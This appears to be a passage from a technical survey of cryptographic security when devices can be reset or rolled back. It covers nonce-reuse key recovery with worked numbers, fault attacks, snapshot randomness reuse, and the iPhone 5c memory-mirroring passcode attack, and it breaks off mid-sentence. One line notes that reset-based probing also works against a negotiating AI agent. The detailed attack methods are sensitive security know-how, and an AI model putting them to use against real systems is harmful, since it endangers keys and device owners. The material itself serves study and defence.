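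In the first setting, CR1, the impersonator can run any number of overlapping sessions with copies of Alice and reset those copies at will. The impersonator then loses this access and must convince Bob that she is Alice. A thief who takes a card and returns it before trying to impersonate its owner is in this position.

In CR2, the impersonator can still query and reset Alice while she talks to Bob. For example, a dishonest shop terminal might hold Alice's card while an accomplice stands at Bob's door. Security is harder to define in this setting, because the impersonator can always make Bob accept by passing messages between him and Alice. Bellare and colleagues don't count this as an attack, since Alice took part. In their definition, Alice and Bob each compute a session identifier, which is used to distinguish relaying from impersonation.

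### Four constructions

The simplest construction uses digital signatures. Bob sends a random challenge and Alice returns her signature on it. Without resets, this is safe because Bob's challenge will almost certainly not be among those the impersonator chose for Alice to sign earlier. With resets, the impersonator can also make Alice sign different challenges with the same random bits, which the usual definition of a secure signature scheme does not cover. A signer that relies on memory has a similar problem, because a reset undoes updates to that memory.

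Bellare and colleagues therefore require a signing algorithm that uses neither random bits nor memory, so that a reset changes nothing. In CR1, the impersonator's chance of success is then at most

(chance of forging a signature) + q / 2^v,

where q is the number of queries to Alice and v is the length of the challenge in bits. With 2^40 queries, about a trillion, and 128-bit challenges, the second term is 2^(−88). Suitable signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so identification under resets needs only this minimal assumption. For CR2, Alice has to send a challenge of her own as well.

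In the second construction, Bob encrypts a random challenge under Alice's public key, and Alice proves her identity by decrypting it. She needs no random bits here either. An impersonator can first ask Alice to decrypt ciphertexts of its choice, so the encryption scheme must be secure against this kind of attack, called a chosen-ciphertext attack.

The third construction keeps an ordinary three-message protocol and repairs it as in the square-root example, where the verifier commits to its challenge and the prover derives its random bits from that commitment. To prove this secure, Bellare and colleagues turn an impersonator against the repaired protocol into one against the original. They need a commitment with a trapdoor, like the one in the public-key protocol of Canetti and colleagues. The proof runs as follows:

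1. Commit to a string of zeros and send the commitment to the impersonator.
2. Forward the impersonator's first message to a verifier of the original protocol, who replies with a challenge.
3. Use the trapdoor to open the commitment to that challenge.
4. Forward the impersonator's answer to the verifier.

If the impersonator can fool Bob, this procedure fools the original verifier. Only the proof uses the trapdoor. The method works for most well-known practical identification protocols.

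In the fourth construction, which uses resettable zero-knowledge, Alice's public key is a true statement from a problem whose true and false statements nobody can tell apart. Her secret is the witness, and she identifies herself by proving the statement. An impersonator who succeeded in CR1 could be used to tell such statements apart. The tester has the simulator, which needs no witness, play Alice during the first phase, and then checks whether the impersonator can convince a verifier. The impersonator succeeds if the statement is true, as she would after talking to the real Alice, but soundness makes her fail if it is false.

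Bellare and colleagues conclude that "identification is much easier than zero-knowledge". In the signature protocol, Bob gets Alice's signature on a string he chose. He could not have produced it alone and can show it to anyone, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge. But a signature on an old challenge doesn't answer a new one, and the protocol is safe as long as Alice uses this key for nothing else. Fischlin (2001), in *Trapdoor Commitment Schemes and Their Applications*, notes that the repaired three-message protocols are not known to be zero-knowledge either.

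### How a repeated nonce reveals a signing key

Many common signature schemes do use random bits, so they don't meet the condition for the signature protocol. In a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a secret random number k, called a nonce, and computes R = g^k in some group. A hash of R and the message gives the challenge c. The response is

s = k + c·x mod q,

where x is the signing key and q is the size of the group.

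A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 47, which repeat after 23 steps, so q = 23. The signing key is 7 and the public key is 2^7, which leaves a remainder of 34. Suppose a reset makes the signer use the nonce 5 for two different messages:

| Message | Nonce | R | Challenge | Response modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 32 | 3 | 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 3 |
| Second | 5 | 32 | 10 | 5 + 10 × 7 = 75, which leaves 6 |

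A single response gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, the key and the nonce, so every key fits with some nonce. Both signatures have R = 32, so they use the same nonce, and subtracting one response from the other removes it. The responses differ by 3 and the challenges differ by 7, so the key is 3 divided by 7 modulo 23. The inverse of 7 modulo 23 is 10, so the signing key is 3 × 10 = 30, which reduces to 7.

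Adding 1 to the old nonce after each reset would not help. The second response would be 7 instead of 6, and an attacker who guessed the rule would subtract 1 and continue as before. *Breaking ECDSA with Two Affinely Related Nonces* (2025) gives the corresponding attack on ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The attack needs only two signatures whose nonces have a known linear relationship.

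ECDSA keys also leak if nonces repeat exactly or are predictable. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) gives the example of Sony's PlayStation 3, whose signing key attackers recovered because its nonces were predictable. In *Related Randomness Attacks for Public Key Encryption*, Paterson, Schuldt and Sibborn (2014) consider randomness failures endemic in deployed systems.

### Deterministic nonces

The usual fix is to compute the nonce from the message with a pseudorandom function, which leaves signature verification unchanged. Paterson and colleagues describe this as a folklore technique in which the signer includes the function's key in its private key.

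After a reset, the signer now uses a different nonce for each distinct message, so subtracting one response from the other no longer cancels the nonce. Signing an old message again only reproduces the old signature.

Two common specifications use this method. RFC 6979 (2013) applies it to ECDSA and its predecessor DSA, and EdDSA, a scheme similar to Schnorr's, has it built in. They differ in where the function's key comes from, and *Deterministic ECDSA on secp256k1* (Prosianoi, 2026) shows that this difference matters for the security proof.

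RFC 6979 uses the signing key to compute the nonces. A pseudorandom function only has to look random to someone who sees only its outputs, but an attacker here also has the public key, which depends on the same secret. Prosianoi constructs a nonce function whose key can be computed from the public key. The function is still pseudorandom in the ordinary sense, but anyone with the public key can recompute every nonce and then recover the signing key from a single signature.

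This counterexample does not break RFC 6979, which uses a different function. Prosianoi also proves that RFC 6979 is as secure as ECDSA with random nonces, up to a small loss, if the core of its hash function behaves like an ideal random function. EdDSA avoids the difficulty by hashing a seed and using one half of the result for signing and the other half for nonces. With independent keys, the ordinary security of the pseudorandom function is enough.

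### How a hardware fault defeats the repair

A deterministic signer that signs the same message twice uses the same nonce twice, as if someone had reset it. This is normally harmless, because the challenge is also the same. But a hardware fault can change the challenge:

1. The signer signs a message with the nonce 5. The challenge is 3 and the response is 3.
2. The attacker asks for a signature on the same message, and the signer derives the nonce 5 again.
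3. A fault corrupts R just before the signer hashes it, so the challenge becomes 10.
4. The signer returns the corrupted R and the response 6.

The second signature is invalid, but the attacker can compute its challenge from the corrupted R and the message. The two responses then reveal the key 7, as they did after a reset. The resetting adversary in the formal definition cannot corrupt values in a device's memory, so a proof of security against resets doesn't rule out this attack.

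In *Security of Hedged Fiat–Shamir Signatures under Fault Attacks*, Aranha, Orlandi and colleagues report that fault attacks have been shown in practice to recover the whole signing key from deterministic schemes, including EdDSA. The same weakness affects deterministic Dilithium, the basis of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. According to *Rank Ceiling for Twiddle-Perturbation Faults on the Forward NTT* (2026), a fault in deterministic Dilithium can change the challenge without changing the secret mask, which acts as the nonce.

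An attacker can sometimes cause faults without holding the device. *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) gives the example of Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory that the attacker should not be able to access, possibly on a shared cloud server. It adds that protocols such as TLS and SSH prevent some fault attacks by including a random number in the message to be signed, which makes it hard for an attacker to get the same message signed twice.

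They also warn against deterministic nonces when several parties produce a signature together, where an attack needs no fault. The challenge depends on every party's contribution, so a dishonest participant can repeat the session with a different contribution and give an honest participant a second challenge for the same nonce.

### Hedged signing

Hedged signing computes the nonce from the secret key, the message and fresh randomness. For the common version of EdDSA, Preuß Mattsson and colleagues propose two steps:

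1. Hash the secret nonce key together with 32 random bytes Z, and keep half of the result as a temporary key.
2. Hash the temporary key together with the message to get the nonce.

Existing keys and verification software continue to work. Z should be secret, but it doesn't have to be perfectly random, because the nonce also depends on the secret key and the message. The effect of a reset depends on what repeats:

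| Z | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New | Same | A new nonce, so the fault attack above fails |
| Repeated | Different | A new nonce, as in deterministic signing |
| Repeated | Same | The old nonce, so a fault can again expose the key |

Hedging therefore protects against a reset alone or this kind of fault alone, but an attacker who can both restore Z and cause such a fault can attack the signer as if signing were deterministic.

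Other faults can succeed even when Z is new. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues say that hedging does not necessarily stop faults that make the processor skip an instruction. Liardet's *Hedged Dilithium Dis-Faulting* (2025) reviews a 2024 paper by Krahmer, Pessl, Land and Güneysu that presents new fault attacks on hedged ML-DSA. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) uses Rowhammer to forge signatures in the hash-based scheme SLH-DSA. For some parameter sets, this takes a few hours of hammering and a few minutes of computation, whether signing is deterministic or randomised.

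### What standards recommend and what software does

No single rule covers all schemes. *Zirah* (2026) explains that ML-DSA allows both deterministic and hedged signing, and Preuß Mattsson and colleagues report that hedged signing is the default. For ECDSA, they report that the US standards agency NIST warns about fault attacks but says deterministic signing may be desirable for devices without good randomness. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, advises extra care with deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA.

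A March 2025 draft by Preuß Mattsson and colleagues recommends hedging wherever faults or side channels, such as power consumption, are a concern. It would update both RFC 6979 and the EdDSA specification. RFC 6979 already permits extra input to the nonce calculation, but adding randomness to EdDSA does not comply with its current specification. The draft expired in September 2025 without becoming a standard.

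Most cryptocurrency software has not adopted hedging. Prosianoi examined 31 implementations of ECDSA for secp256k1, the curve used in Bitcoin and Ethereum, and found that 28 sign deterministically without added randomness. None of the 18 libraries among the 31 hedges by default, although nine offer it as an option. OpenSSL 3.x, a general-purpose library, does hedge by default.

Hedging is the better default for a signer that someone may reset, if a random number generator is available. If the generator fails or repeats its output, the signer is no less secure than a deterministic one.

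### Encryption with repeated random bits

A sender who encrypts a message also needs random bits, and repeating them can reveal the message. For example, in ElGamal encryption with the same numbers as before, the receiver's private key is 7 and the public key is 34. The sender picks a random r and sends 2^r and the message multiplied by 34^r, both modulo 47.

Suppose a reset makes the sender use r = 3 twice. The sender then multiplies both messages by 34³, which leaves a remainder of 12. The message 2 becomes (8, 24) and the message 3 becomes (8, 36). An attacker who knows that the first message was 2 can recover the second without the private key, by dividing 24 by 2 to get 12 and then dividing 36 by 12 to get 3.

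In 2010, Yilek defined security for public-key encryption when the sender can be reset. As Paterson and colleagues describe the model, the attacker doesn't know the sender's random bits but can force the sender to reuse them. The attacker can also choose the messages and have the sender encrypt them under public keys the attacker created.

The attack is stronger if the attacker can supply its own public key. In some schemes, such as RSA-OAEP, the receiver recovers the sender's random bits along with the message. An attacker can reset the sender so that it reuses the same bits, ask for an encryption under the attacker's key, and decrypt the result to learn them. It can then use those bits to encrypt each likely message under the real receiver's key and see which result matches the ciphertext it wants to read.

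Yilek's repair also uses derived randomness. The sender uses its random bits as the key of a pseudorandom function, applies the function to the public key and the message, and uses the output as the randomness for encryption. In the ElGamal example, the sender might then use r = 3 for the message 2 and r = 9 for the message 3. The second ciphertext becomes (42, 14), and an attacker who divides 14 by the old multiplier 12 gets 9 instead of the message 3. An attacker who creates its own key learns only the bits derived for that key.

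### Hedged encryption and related random bits

Yilek's repair assumes that the original random bits were good and that the attacker doesn't know them. Hedged encryption, which Bellare and others introduced in 2009, is designed for bits that may be poor from the start. It remains secure as long as the message and the random bits together are hard enough to guess. For example, a message consisting of a long random password can make up for a weak random number generator, but a yes-or-no message can't.

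Paterson and colleagues point out two limits of this approach. If the message and the bits are both easy to guess, there may be no security. The definition also assumes that the attacker doesn't see the receiver's public key until the sender has finished encrypting, which is unrealistic for a key that is meant to be public.

"Related Randomness Attacks for Public Key Encryption" extends Yilek's model to cases where the random bits after a reset are related to the old ones but not identical, as experiments with virtual machines have found. In an idealised model of hash functions, the sender can protect against many such relationships by hashing its random value together with the public key and the message. This doesn't work if the relationship forces the random value to a constant the attacker knows, because the attacker could then compute the sender's ciphertext for any message.

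### Why a repeated message shows

Encryption takes the public key, the message and the random bits as inputs. If all three repeat, the ciphertext repeats too. Yilek's repair can't prevent this, because its pseudorandom function also receives the same key and input.

In the standard test for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. With resets, the attacker can always win:

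1. It asks the sender to encrypt "yes" for the receiver.
2. It resets the sender and submits the pair "yes" and "no".
3. If the new ciphertext equals the old one, the message was "yes". Otherwise it was "no".

Yilek's definition therefore restricts what the attacker may ask while the sender reuses the same random bits. The attacker may not request an ordinary encryption, under the receiver's key, of any message in its test pairs. Any two test pairs must also have equal first messages exactly when they have equal second messages. Otherwise the attacker could submit ("yes", "yes") and then ("yes", "no"), and two equal ciphertexts would show that the sender was encrypting the first message of each pair.

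These rules keep the definition achievable, but they don't remove the leak in practice. If a sender encrypts a yes-or-no answer, goes back to an earlier state and encrypts its answer again with the same random bits, anyone who sees both ciphertexts can tell whether the answer changed.

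## What a reset reveals even through a perfect protocol

A prover in a zero-knowledge proof only confirms that its statement is true, so an attacker who resets it learns nothing from hearing the answer again. Many other programs give answers that depend on the question. For example, a buyer's program might accept or refuse a price based on a secret limit. An attacker can ask such a program a different question after each reset and keep all the answers.

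### Security by comparison with a trusted party

In secure computation, two or more parties compute a function of their private inputs, and each should learn only the result. Cryptographers define this goal by imagining a trusted party that privately receives everyone's input and returns only the result. A real protocol is secure if every efficient attack on it can be matched by an attack in this ideal model, so that no efficient test given the attacker's and the honest party's outputs together can tell which setting produced them.

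The definition doesn't protect anything that follows from the result. If two colleagues compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own salary to find the other's.

In 2009, Goyal and Sahai, in *Resettably Secure Computation*, extended the definition to a smart card that its user can reset. In their ideal model, a dishonest user can do the following:

1. The user chooses an incarnation of the card, which fixes the card's secret input and random tape.
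2. The card sends its input to the trusted party. The user sends any input it likes.
3. The trusted party computes the result and gives it to the user first.
4. The user decides whether the card also receives the result or only a notice that the run has failed.
5. At any point, the user may send a reset. Everything returns to step 1, and the user can choose any incarnation and a new input.

The ideal attacker may therefore query the trusted party repeatedly about the same secret, with a new input each time. Goyal and Sahai allow this because anyone who holds the card can already do the same by cutting the power after each run. No protocol can prevent this if the card keeps no record of earlier runs, so a definition that allowed only one query would be impossible to meet for most functions.

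### The secret price limit

Suppose a buyer's program holds a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. A seller enters a price, and the program returns yes if the price is at or below the limit and no otherwise. If the protocol is perfect, the seller learns only this answer, so one completed run reveals one comparison.

In an ordinary negotiation, the seller can't ask many questions. A yes at $513 means a sale at $513, and a no may end the talks. Resets remove both costs, because the program forgets that it agreed or refused. The seller can then find the limit by binary search, choosing each price so that the answer halves the range. If the limit is $700, the search goes as follows:

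| Run | Price | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 769 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 641 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 705 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 673 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 689 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 697 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 701 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 699 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 700 | Yes | 700 |

Ten yes-or-no answers are always enough because they have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. Nine have only 512, which is too few. The seller gets one answer from the first run and one after each of nine resets. After a tenth reset, it asks for $700, and the program accepts as if this were the first offer.

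The ten answers depend only on the price and the limit, so they stay the same whether the program reuses its random bits, draws new ones or derives them from the seller's messages. The search works against anything that answers this way, including an AI agent that negotiates for its owner.

Goyal and Sahai call the resettable setting "unsuitable" for one such function, Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people learn who is richer without revealing their wealth.

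A designer who can't prevent resets can still change the function. For example, the program could round its limit down to a multiple of 64 before comparing. It would then treat every limit from 640 to 703 as 640, and an attacker couldn't tell them apart however many questions it asked. But a buyer with a limit of $700 would refuse an offer of $690. Goyal and Sahai suggest that techniques from privacy-preserving data analysis may help designers create functions that suit resettable devices.

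### How a protocol keeps the attacker to the answers

With an ordinary protocol, resets may reveal much more than the answers. Goyal and Sahai give the example of a device that signs messages without seeing them, as long as the messages meet some condition. If the device used a traditional two-party protocol, resets might reveal the entire signing key. With a resettably secure protocol, whoever holds the device gains only the ability to sign messages that meet the condition.

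Goyal and Sahai construct such a protocol for every efficiently computable function. They start from any protocol that is secure when both parties follow its instructions, and add commitments and proofs that force them to do so. For the price limit, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The seller commits to its price and to random bits of its own.
2. The buyer's program applies a pseudorandom function to this first message and uses the output for almost all its random choices.
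3. The program commits to its limit.
4. The two run the original protocol. With each message, the sender proves that it follows from the values committed earlier.

After a reset, a new price therefore requires a new first message, which gives the program new random bits. The seller's proofs must be resettably sound because the seller can reset the program that checks them.

The need for resettable soundness also limits how security can be proved. A resettably sound zero-knowledge argument is a special case of two-party computation, so the simulator for the general protocol must use the attacker's code.

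The protocol protects only a party chosen in advance. For more than two parties, Goyal and Sahai give another protocol that allows every party to be reset, as long as a majority are honest. This protocol can be secure only against attackers with limited computing power, for the same reason as resettably sound zero-knowledge.

### How many answers the attacker gets

The security proof allows for a simulator that may need more than one answer from the trusted party for each run. In Goyal and Sahai's construction, the number of resets the simulator needs is only polynomially related to the number the real attacker makes. Goyal, Gupta and Jain, who study overlapping sessions, treat the information a simulator obtains from the trusted party as an upper bound on what the real attacker may have learned. For a signing key, the difference between three queries and 30 hardly matters. But if the simulator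 needed ten queries to imitate three runs with the buyer's program, the proof would not rule out the seller finding the limit in those three runs. Goyal and Sahai leave a tighter count as an open problem.

Resettably secure protocols offer a stronger guarantee when resets fail. The device counts its runs and derives its random bits from the counter. If the counter keeps its value, each run uses independent bits and the protocol has the traditional guarantee, which allows the attacker no extra queries. If an attacker resets the device, it can at most get the effect of several runs with inputs of its choice.

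The extra queries explain why general protocols exist for resets but not for overlapping sessions, where the usual definition allows the ideal attacker only one query per session. Goyal's *Positive Results for Concurrently Secure Computation in the Plain Model* explains that when the simulator rewinds one session, it may also undo another that ran in the meantime, and the attacker may enter a different input when the other session runs again. The simulator then needs a second answer for the same session, which only the definition for resets allows it to request.

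*Impossibility Results for Static Input Secure Computation* (Garg, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues, 2012) proves that broad classes of functions have no secure protocol for overlapping sessions, even if the parties fix all their inputs beforehand. Goyal and Sahai's protocols can therefore be secure against resets but not secure, in the usual sense, when sessions overlap. This can't happen with zero-knowledge proofs, because an attacker gains nothing by asking the trusted party to confirm the same true statement twice.

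### Protocols whose parties keep no state

Goyal and Sahai's two-party protocol fails completely if an attacker resets the user instead of the card. In *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* (2011), Goyal and Maji studied an attacker who can reset any honest party and control any number of the others.

Stateless protocols are designed so that no party has to remember anything between messages. A server that keeps track of unfinished conversations can run out of memory if an attacker opens too many of them. A stateless server avoids this by applying one fixed function to each incoming message.

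Any resettably secure protocol can be made stateless. Each party encrypts its current state, adds a code that exposes any alteration, and sends both along with its message. The other party returns them with its reply, and the first party decrypts the state and continues. The other party can't read or change the state, but it can return an old one, which has the same effect as a reset, so the original protocol has to withstand resets. Chung and colleagues note that, conversely, a stateless protocol that is secure over many runs is also secure against resets.

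Goyal and Maji's protocol covers most functions, but not those that behave like a pseudorandom function. They claimed in their conference paper that it covered every efficiently computable function, but withdrew the claim in a corrected version.

The exact condition is that the answers must be predictable from a short hint. An efficient algorithm must be able to compress any list of the attacker's questions and the answers it received into this hint, whose maximum length does not depend on the number of questions. A second efficient algorithm must then be able to work out each answer from the hint, the question and the earlier part of the list.

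The price limit meets this condition. The hint is the highest price the program has accepted, or $1 if it has accepted none. The program accepted every listed price up to the hint and rejected every higher one. The hint needs only ten bits, even for a million questions.

Now suppose the secret is a 128-bit key, and each answer is the output of a pseudorandom function on the attacker's question. A thousand 128-bit answers look like 128,000 random bits, which no efficient algorithm can compress into a short hint. The key would be a perfect hint, but nobody can find it efficiently from the answers.

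The simulator needs the hint because, like Barak's simulator, it commits to a program that must predict a random string that arrives later. Before the string arrives, the attacker may get answers from the trusted party, and the program must reproduce those answers to predict what the attacker does next. Goyal and Maji give the program the hint and lengthen the random string by the same number of bits. The string must stay longer than the hint, because otherwise a cheating prover could use the string itself as the hint.

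Goyal and Maji do not prove that the excluded functions are impossible to compute securely. Goyal later proved impossibility in a related setting, where one party uses the same input in many overlapping sessions and the function evaluates a pseudorandom function under a key that party has committed to. His theorem covers simulators that use the attacker's code, but that setting's definition allows only one query per session, so the theorem doesn't settle what is possible with resets. When only one predetermined party can be reset, Goyal and Sahai's protocol handles pseudorandom functions too.

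### Three kinds of secret

Even with a secure protocol, what happens to a secret under unlimited questions depends on the function that uses it:

| Kind of secret | Example | What resets give the attacker | What derived randomness protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set of answers reveals it | A signing key | Signatures, but not the key | The key |
| Answers reveal it gradually | A price limit | The limit, after ten answers | Only what the answers don't reveal |
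| Only a limit on questions protects it | A four-digit PIN | The PIN, after at most 10,000 guesses | Nothing that unlimited guesses would reveal |

Derived randomness prevents the protocol's own messages from leaking the secret, if the protocol also has the commitments and proofs it needs. This fully protects the signing key because the signatures don't reveal the key either, though the attacker can still have the device sign any number of permitted messages. Goyal and Sahai consider resettable devices most useful for functions like this, where the device's input is a cryptographic key and the output is "cryptographic" in nature. But a function with unpredictable outputs can fall outside Goyal and Maji's result, so it may be hardest to protect both sides when the outputs reveal the least about the secret.

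Gradual leaks also occur in protocols that companies and health services might use to compare lists of people. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2022) attack protocols that reveal only how many entries two lists share. In a contact-tracing example, their attack finds 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients in 135 runs. Jiang, Du and Yan also describe the risk that repeated runs could identify individuals.

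Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) study private set union, which gives the combined list without showing which entries both parties had. They recover all the shared entries in two runs by choosing the inputs strategically while otherwise following the protocol. Two runs could be enough because a party can leave out part of its list each time. Suppose Alice's list contains A, B, C and D. If she enters only A and B in the first run, any C or D in the result must come from Bob's list. In the second run she enters only C and D to check for A and B. She doesn't need a reset if Bob agrees to both runs, but a reset would let her repeat the protocol if he had agreed to only one.

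A PIN leaks much more slowly than a price limit. Each wrong guess rules out one of 10,000 possible PINs, whereas each comparison rules out half the remaining price limits. With three guesses, an attacker finds a random PIN with probability 3 in 10,000, which may be acceptable. With resets, the attacker can try all 10,000. Goyal mentions a similar function as an example where the answers are easy to predict, because they are almost always no, even though the secret is hard to learn. A random 128-bit password would need no limit on guesses, because no efficient attacker could try enough of them.

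Software alone can't enforce such a limit. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) points out that anyone can copy a program and run the copy on another input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that a program that runs only once is impossible on classical computers without trusted hardware.

Goldwasser and colleagues use very simple hardware for this purpose. Each device stores two keys and one tamper-proof bit, which starts at 0. The user enters 0 or 1. The device checks that the tamper-proof bit is still 0, sets it to 1 and releases the key that matches the user's choice. It refuses every later request, so the other key is never released.

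The buyer could make its program run only once by scrambling it so that it needs one key for each binary digit of the price. A separate device would supply the key for each digit, so ten devices would be enough for 1,024 possible prices. A seller who asks about $513 uses up all ten and can't then ask about $769, because at least one digit differs and its device will no longer release the other key. The seller learns the result of only one comparison, however often it copies or restarts the software. This protection depends on the devices' tamper-proof bits, just as a limit on PIN guesses depends on a counter. If a reset could return those bits to 0, the seller could collect the remaining keys and continue its search.

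## Resets in deployed machines, and how to detect them

Each device in a one-time program holds a bit that nobody can reset. Most computers have no such bit and keep their counters, keys and random bits in ordinary memory or on disk, which their owners routinely save and restore.

### Browsers and servers restored from one snapshot

A full snapshot of a virtual machine copies its entire state, including active memory. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that restoring the same snapshot twice could make popular programs repeat their random bits. Others had predicted this problem, but nobody had reported it in a real system.

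They started with web browsers. To open a secure connection, a browser at that time usually picked a random secret, encrypted it under the website's public key and sent it. The browser and the website then computed the encryption keys for the session from this secret and from values that anyone on the network could see. The test had three steps:

1. Start the browser in a virtual machine and take a snapshot.
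2. Restore the snapshot and visit one website.
3. Restore the snapshot again and visit a different website.

Firefox sent both websites the same secret in every trial, on Windows and on Linux. Chrome on Linux did the same if it had opened a secure page before the snapshot. The owner of the first website could decrypt the secret and use it to read the browser's traffic with the second, which might be a bank.

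Firefox added new randomness only after every 100 mouse events, so a user who moved the mouse far enough before connecting was safe. Security experts were recommending that people browse inside a virtual machine and return to a clean snapshot after an infection. Users who followed this advice were therefore the most likely to repeat a secret.

The attack on web servers was more serious. Apache, the most widely used server software for secure websites, set up its random number generator when it started. Before each connection, it mixed in only the time in seconds, a process number and some memory contents by default. If two restored copies received a connection at the same second on their own clocks, they could sign with the same random number. An attacker with two such signatures can compute the server's DSA signing key, as in the repeated-nonce example, and then impersonate the server.

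The attacker did not need to see the server's clock. A script tried to connect every tenth of a second after each restore, on the assumption that the server would always take about the same time to start answering. Ristenpart and Yilek ran each configuration five times, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare:

| Virtual machine software | Clock synchronised | Physical computer restarted before every run | Pairs that exposed the signing key |
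|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |

The restored machine often began answering connections before it had synchronised its clock. This left it open to the attack, which synchronising first should have prevented by making the time differ after each restore.

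### When the operating system repeats itself

Restoring a snapshot also returns the operating system's random number generator to its old state. Ristenpart and Yilek therefore doubted that it would be enough for each program to ask the operating system for new random bits just before it needs them.

*Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, 2014) confirmed that Linux's random number generator could repeat its output when a virtual machine was restored from a snapshot. Linux collected unpredictable events, such as the exact timing of hardware signals, in an input pool. It passed new material to the pool that served most programs only when it estimated that the input pool held at least 192 bits of randomness. If the estimate was well below 192 when the snapshot was taken, the pool serving programs received nothing new for some time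 after a restore, and it gave the same output after every restore.

Every snapshot taken in this condition produced repeated output throughout the 30-second test. When another program kept draining the input pool, the repeats continued throughout a two-minute test. The FreeBSD operating system repeated output for up to 100 seconds. Two of the random number services in Windows 7 gave identical sequences after every restore for the full 30 minutes the researchers watched.

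To test whether this could expose a real key, Everspaugh and colleagues had a machine generate an RSA key immediately after it was restored. They restored each of 27 snapshots twice, and one snapshot produced two keys that shared a prime, which is enough to break both. For example, if the two public moduli were 77 and 91, anyone could compute their greatest common divisor, 7, and divide by it to find the other primes, 11 and 13.

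The other 26 snapshots were safe largely by luck. The key generator also used leftover memory contents, which probably differed because Linux loads programs at random addresses. With that feature turned off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical private keys.

### Notices of restoration

A machine cannot tell from its own memory that it has been restored, but it can check for evidence outside that memory. Everspaugh and colleagues suggest a small program that reads the processor's cycle counter every millisecond and treats a large jump as a sign of a restore. The program would use less than 0.5% of the processor's time. Another program might still use old random bits between a restore and the next check.

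A safer method is for the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to signal the restore. Everspaugh and colleagues built Whirlwind, a replacement for Linux's random number generator that responds to this signal. It runs a short loop of instructions whose timing is hard to predict, and collects enough new randomness in about 0.7 milliseconds, before any program can request random bits. In their tests, the generator's internal state was already unpredictable when a program first used it after a restore.

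Hypervisors can now give a virtual machine a generation ID, a number that changes when they restore or copy the machine. In March 2022, *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks* reported that Linux developers were adding support for notices of this change and expected to include it in kernel version 5.18. According to reader comments on the article, FreeBSD passes the notice on to the rest of the system, and Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages accounts on company networks, uses the ID to keep the data it generates unique after a restore.

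A notice to the operating system cannot replace random bits that a program has already drawn. If Firefox had picked its secret before the snapshot, it would still have sent that secret after the restore. A prover restored in the middle of a session still holds its old r. Programs therefore have to receive the notice themselves, discard any unused random bits and abandon unfinished sessions.

The notice also comes from the hypervisor, so the machine has to rely on whoever controls it. This reliance is reasonable when a company restores its own servers, but the notice gives no protection against an operator who wants to rewind the machine secretly.

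### A passcode counter in rewritable memory

New random bits would not have helped the iPhone 5c in the experiment that *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes. The phone limited guesses at its passcode by counting wrong attempts. After five in a row, it imposed a wait of about five seconds, then waits of one minute, five minutes, 15 minutes and an hour. The owner could also set it to erase all its data after ten wrong attempts.

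An attacker could not avoid these limits by copying the encrypted data to a faster computer. The encryption key depended on both the passcode and a secret number built into the phone's main processor, so every guess had to be made on the phone. But the phone stored its record of wrong guesses in a separate flash memory chip, which an attacker could remove and rewrite.

The method had been in the news a few months earlier, when the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone 5c that had belonged to a terrorist suspect. Several experts suggested copying and restoring the memory chip, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters, "It doesn't work". Skorobogatov tested his claim with second-hand phones and less than $100 worth of parts.

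He removed the memory chip with hot air and a thin blade, and connected it to the phone through a plug. He recorded the signals between the chip and the processor to work out their undocumented commands, then copied the chip's contents to a second chip, which took about 80 minutes. After that, he could repeat the following cycle:

1. Start the phone and enter six passcodes, at which point the one-minute wait begins.
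2. Turn the phone off and move the chip to a test board.
3. Find the blocks of memory that have changed and restore them from the copy.
4. Put the chip back in the phone, which again has no record of wrong guesses.

Each cycle took 90 seconds on average. Trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take at most 1,667 cycles, or about 40 hours by Skorobogatov's estimate. He demonstrated the cycle but did not run the whole search.

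Repeated rewriting also wears out the chip, so he cloned it. His first clones would not start the phone because they lacked some hidden pages, but they worked once he copied those too. An attacker can restore one clone while using another, which cuts the time for six guesses to 45 seconds and the full search to about 20 hours. Trying every six-digit passcode would take about three months.

The phone's encryption worked as designed, but the limit on guesses failed because it relied only on a number in memory, which the attacker could restore to its old value. Skorobogatov recommends longer passcodes and a challenge-response check between the processor and the memory, which would make it harder to supply old contents.

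### Why a counter alone is not enough

In a rollback attack, the attacker restores an old saved state. Encrypting the state does not prevent this, because the old state is genuine and passes every check for tampering. A program can recognise the state as old only if it has a record that the attacker cannot roll back too.

The simplest record is a hardware counter that can only increase. The program advances the counter with every change, stores the new value in its saved state, and rejects any saved state whose value does not match the counter. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) explains why this fails if the power goes out at the wrong moment.

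Suppose the counter and the latest saved state both stand at 7, and the program is checking a password. There are two possible orders for the update:

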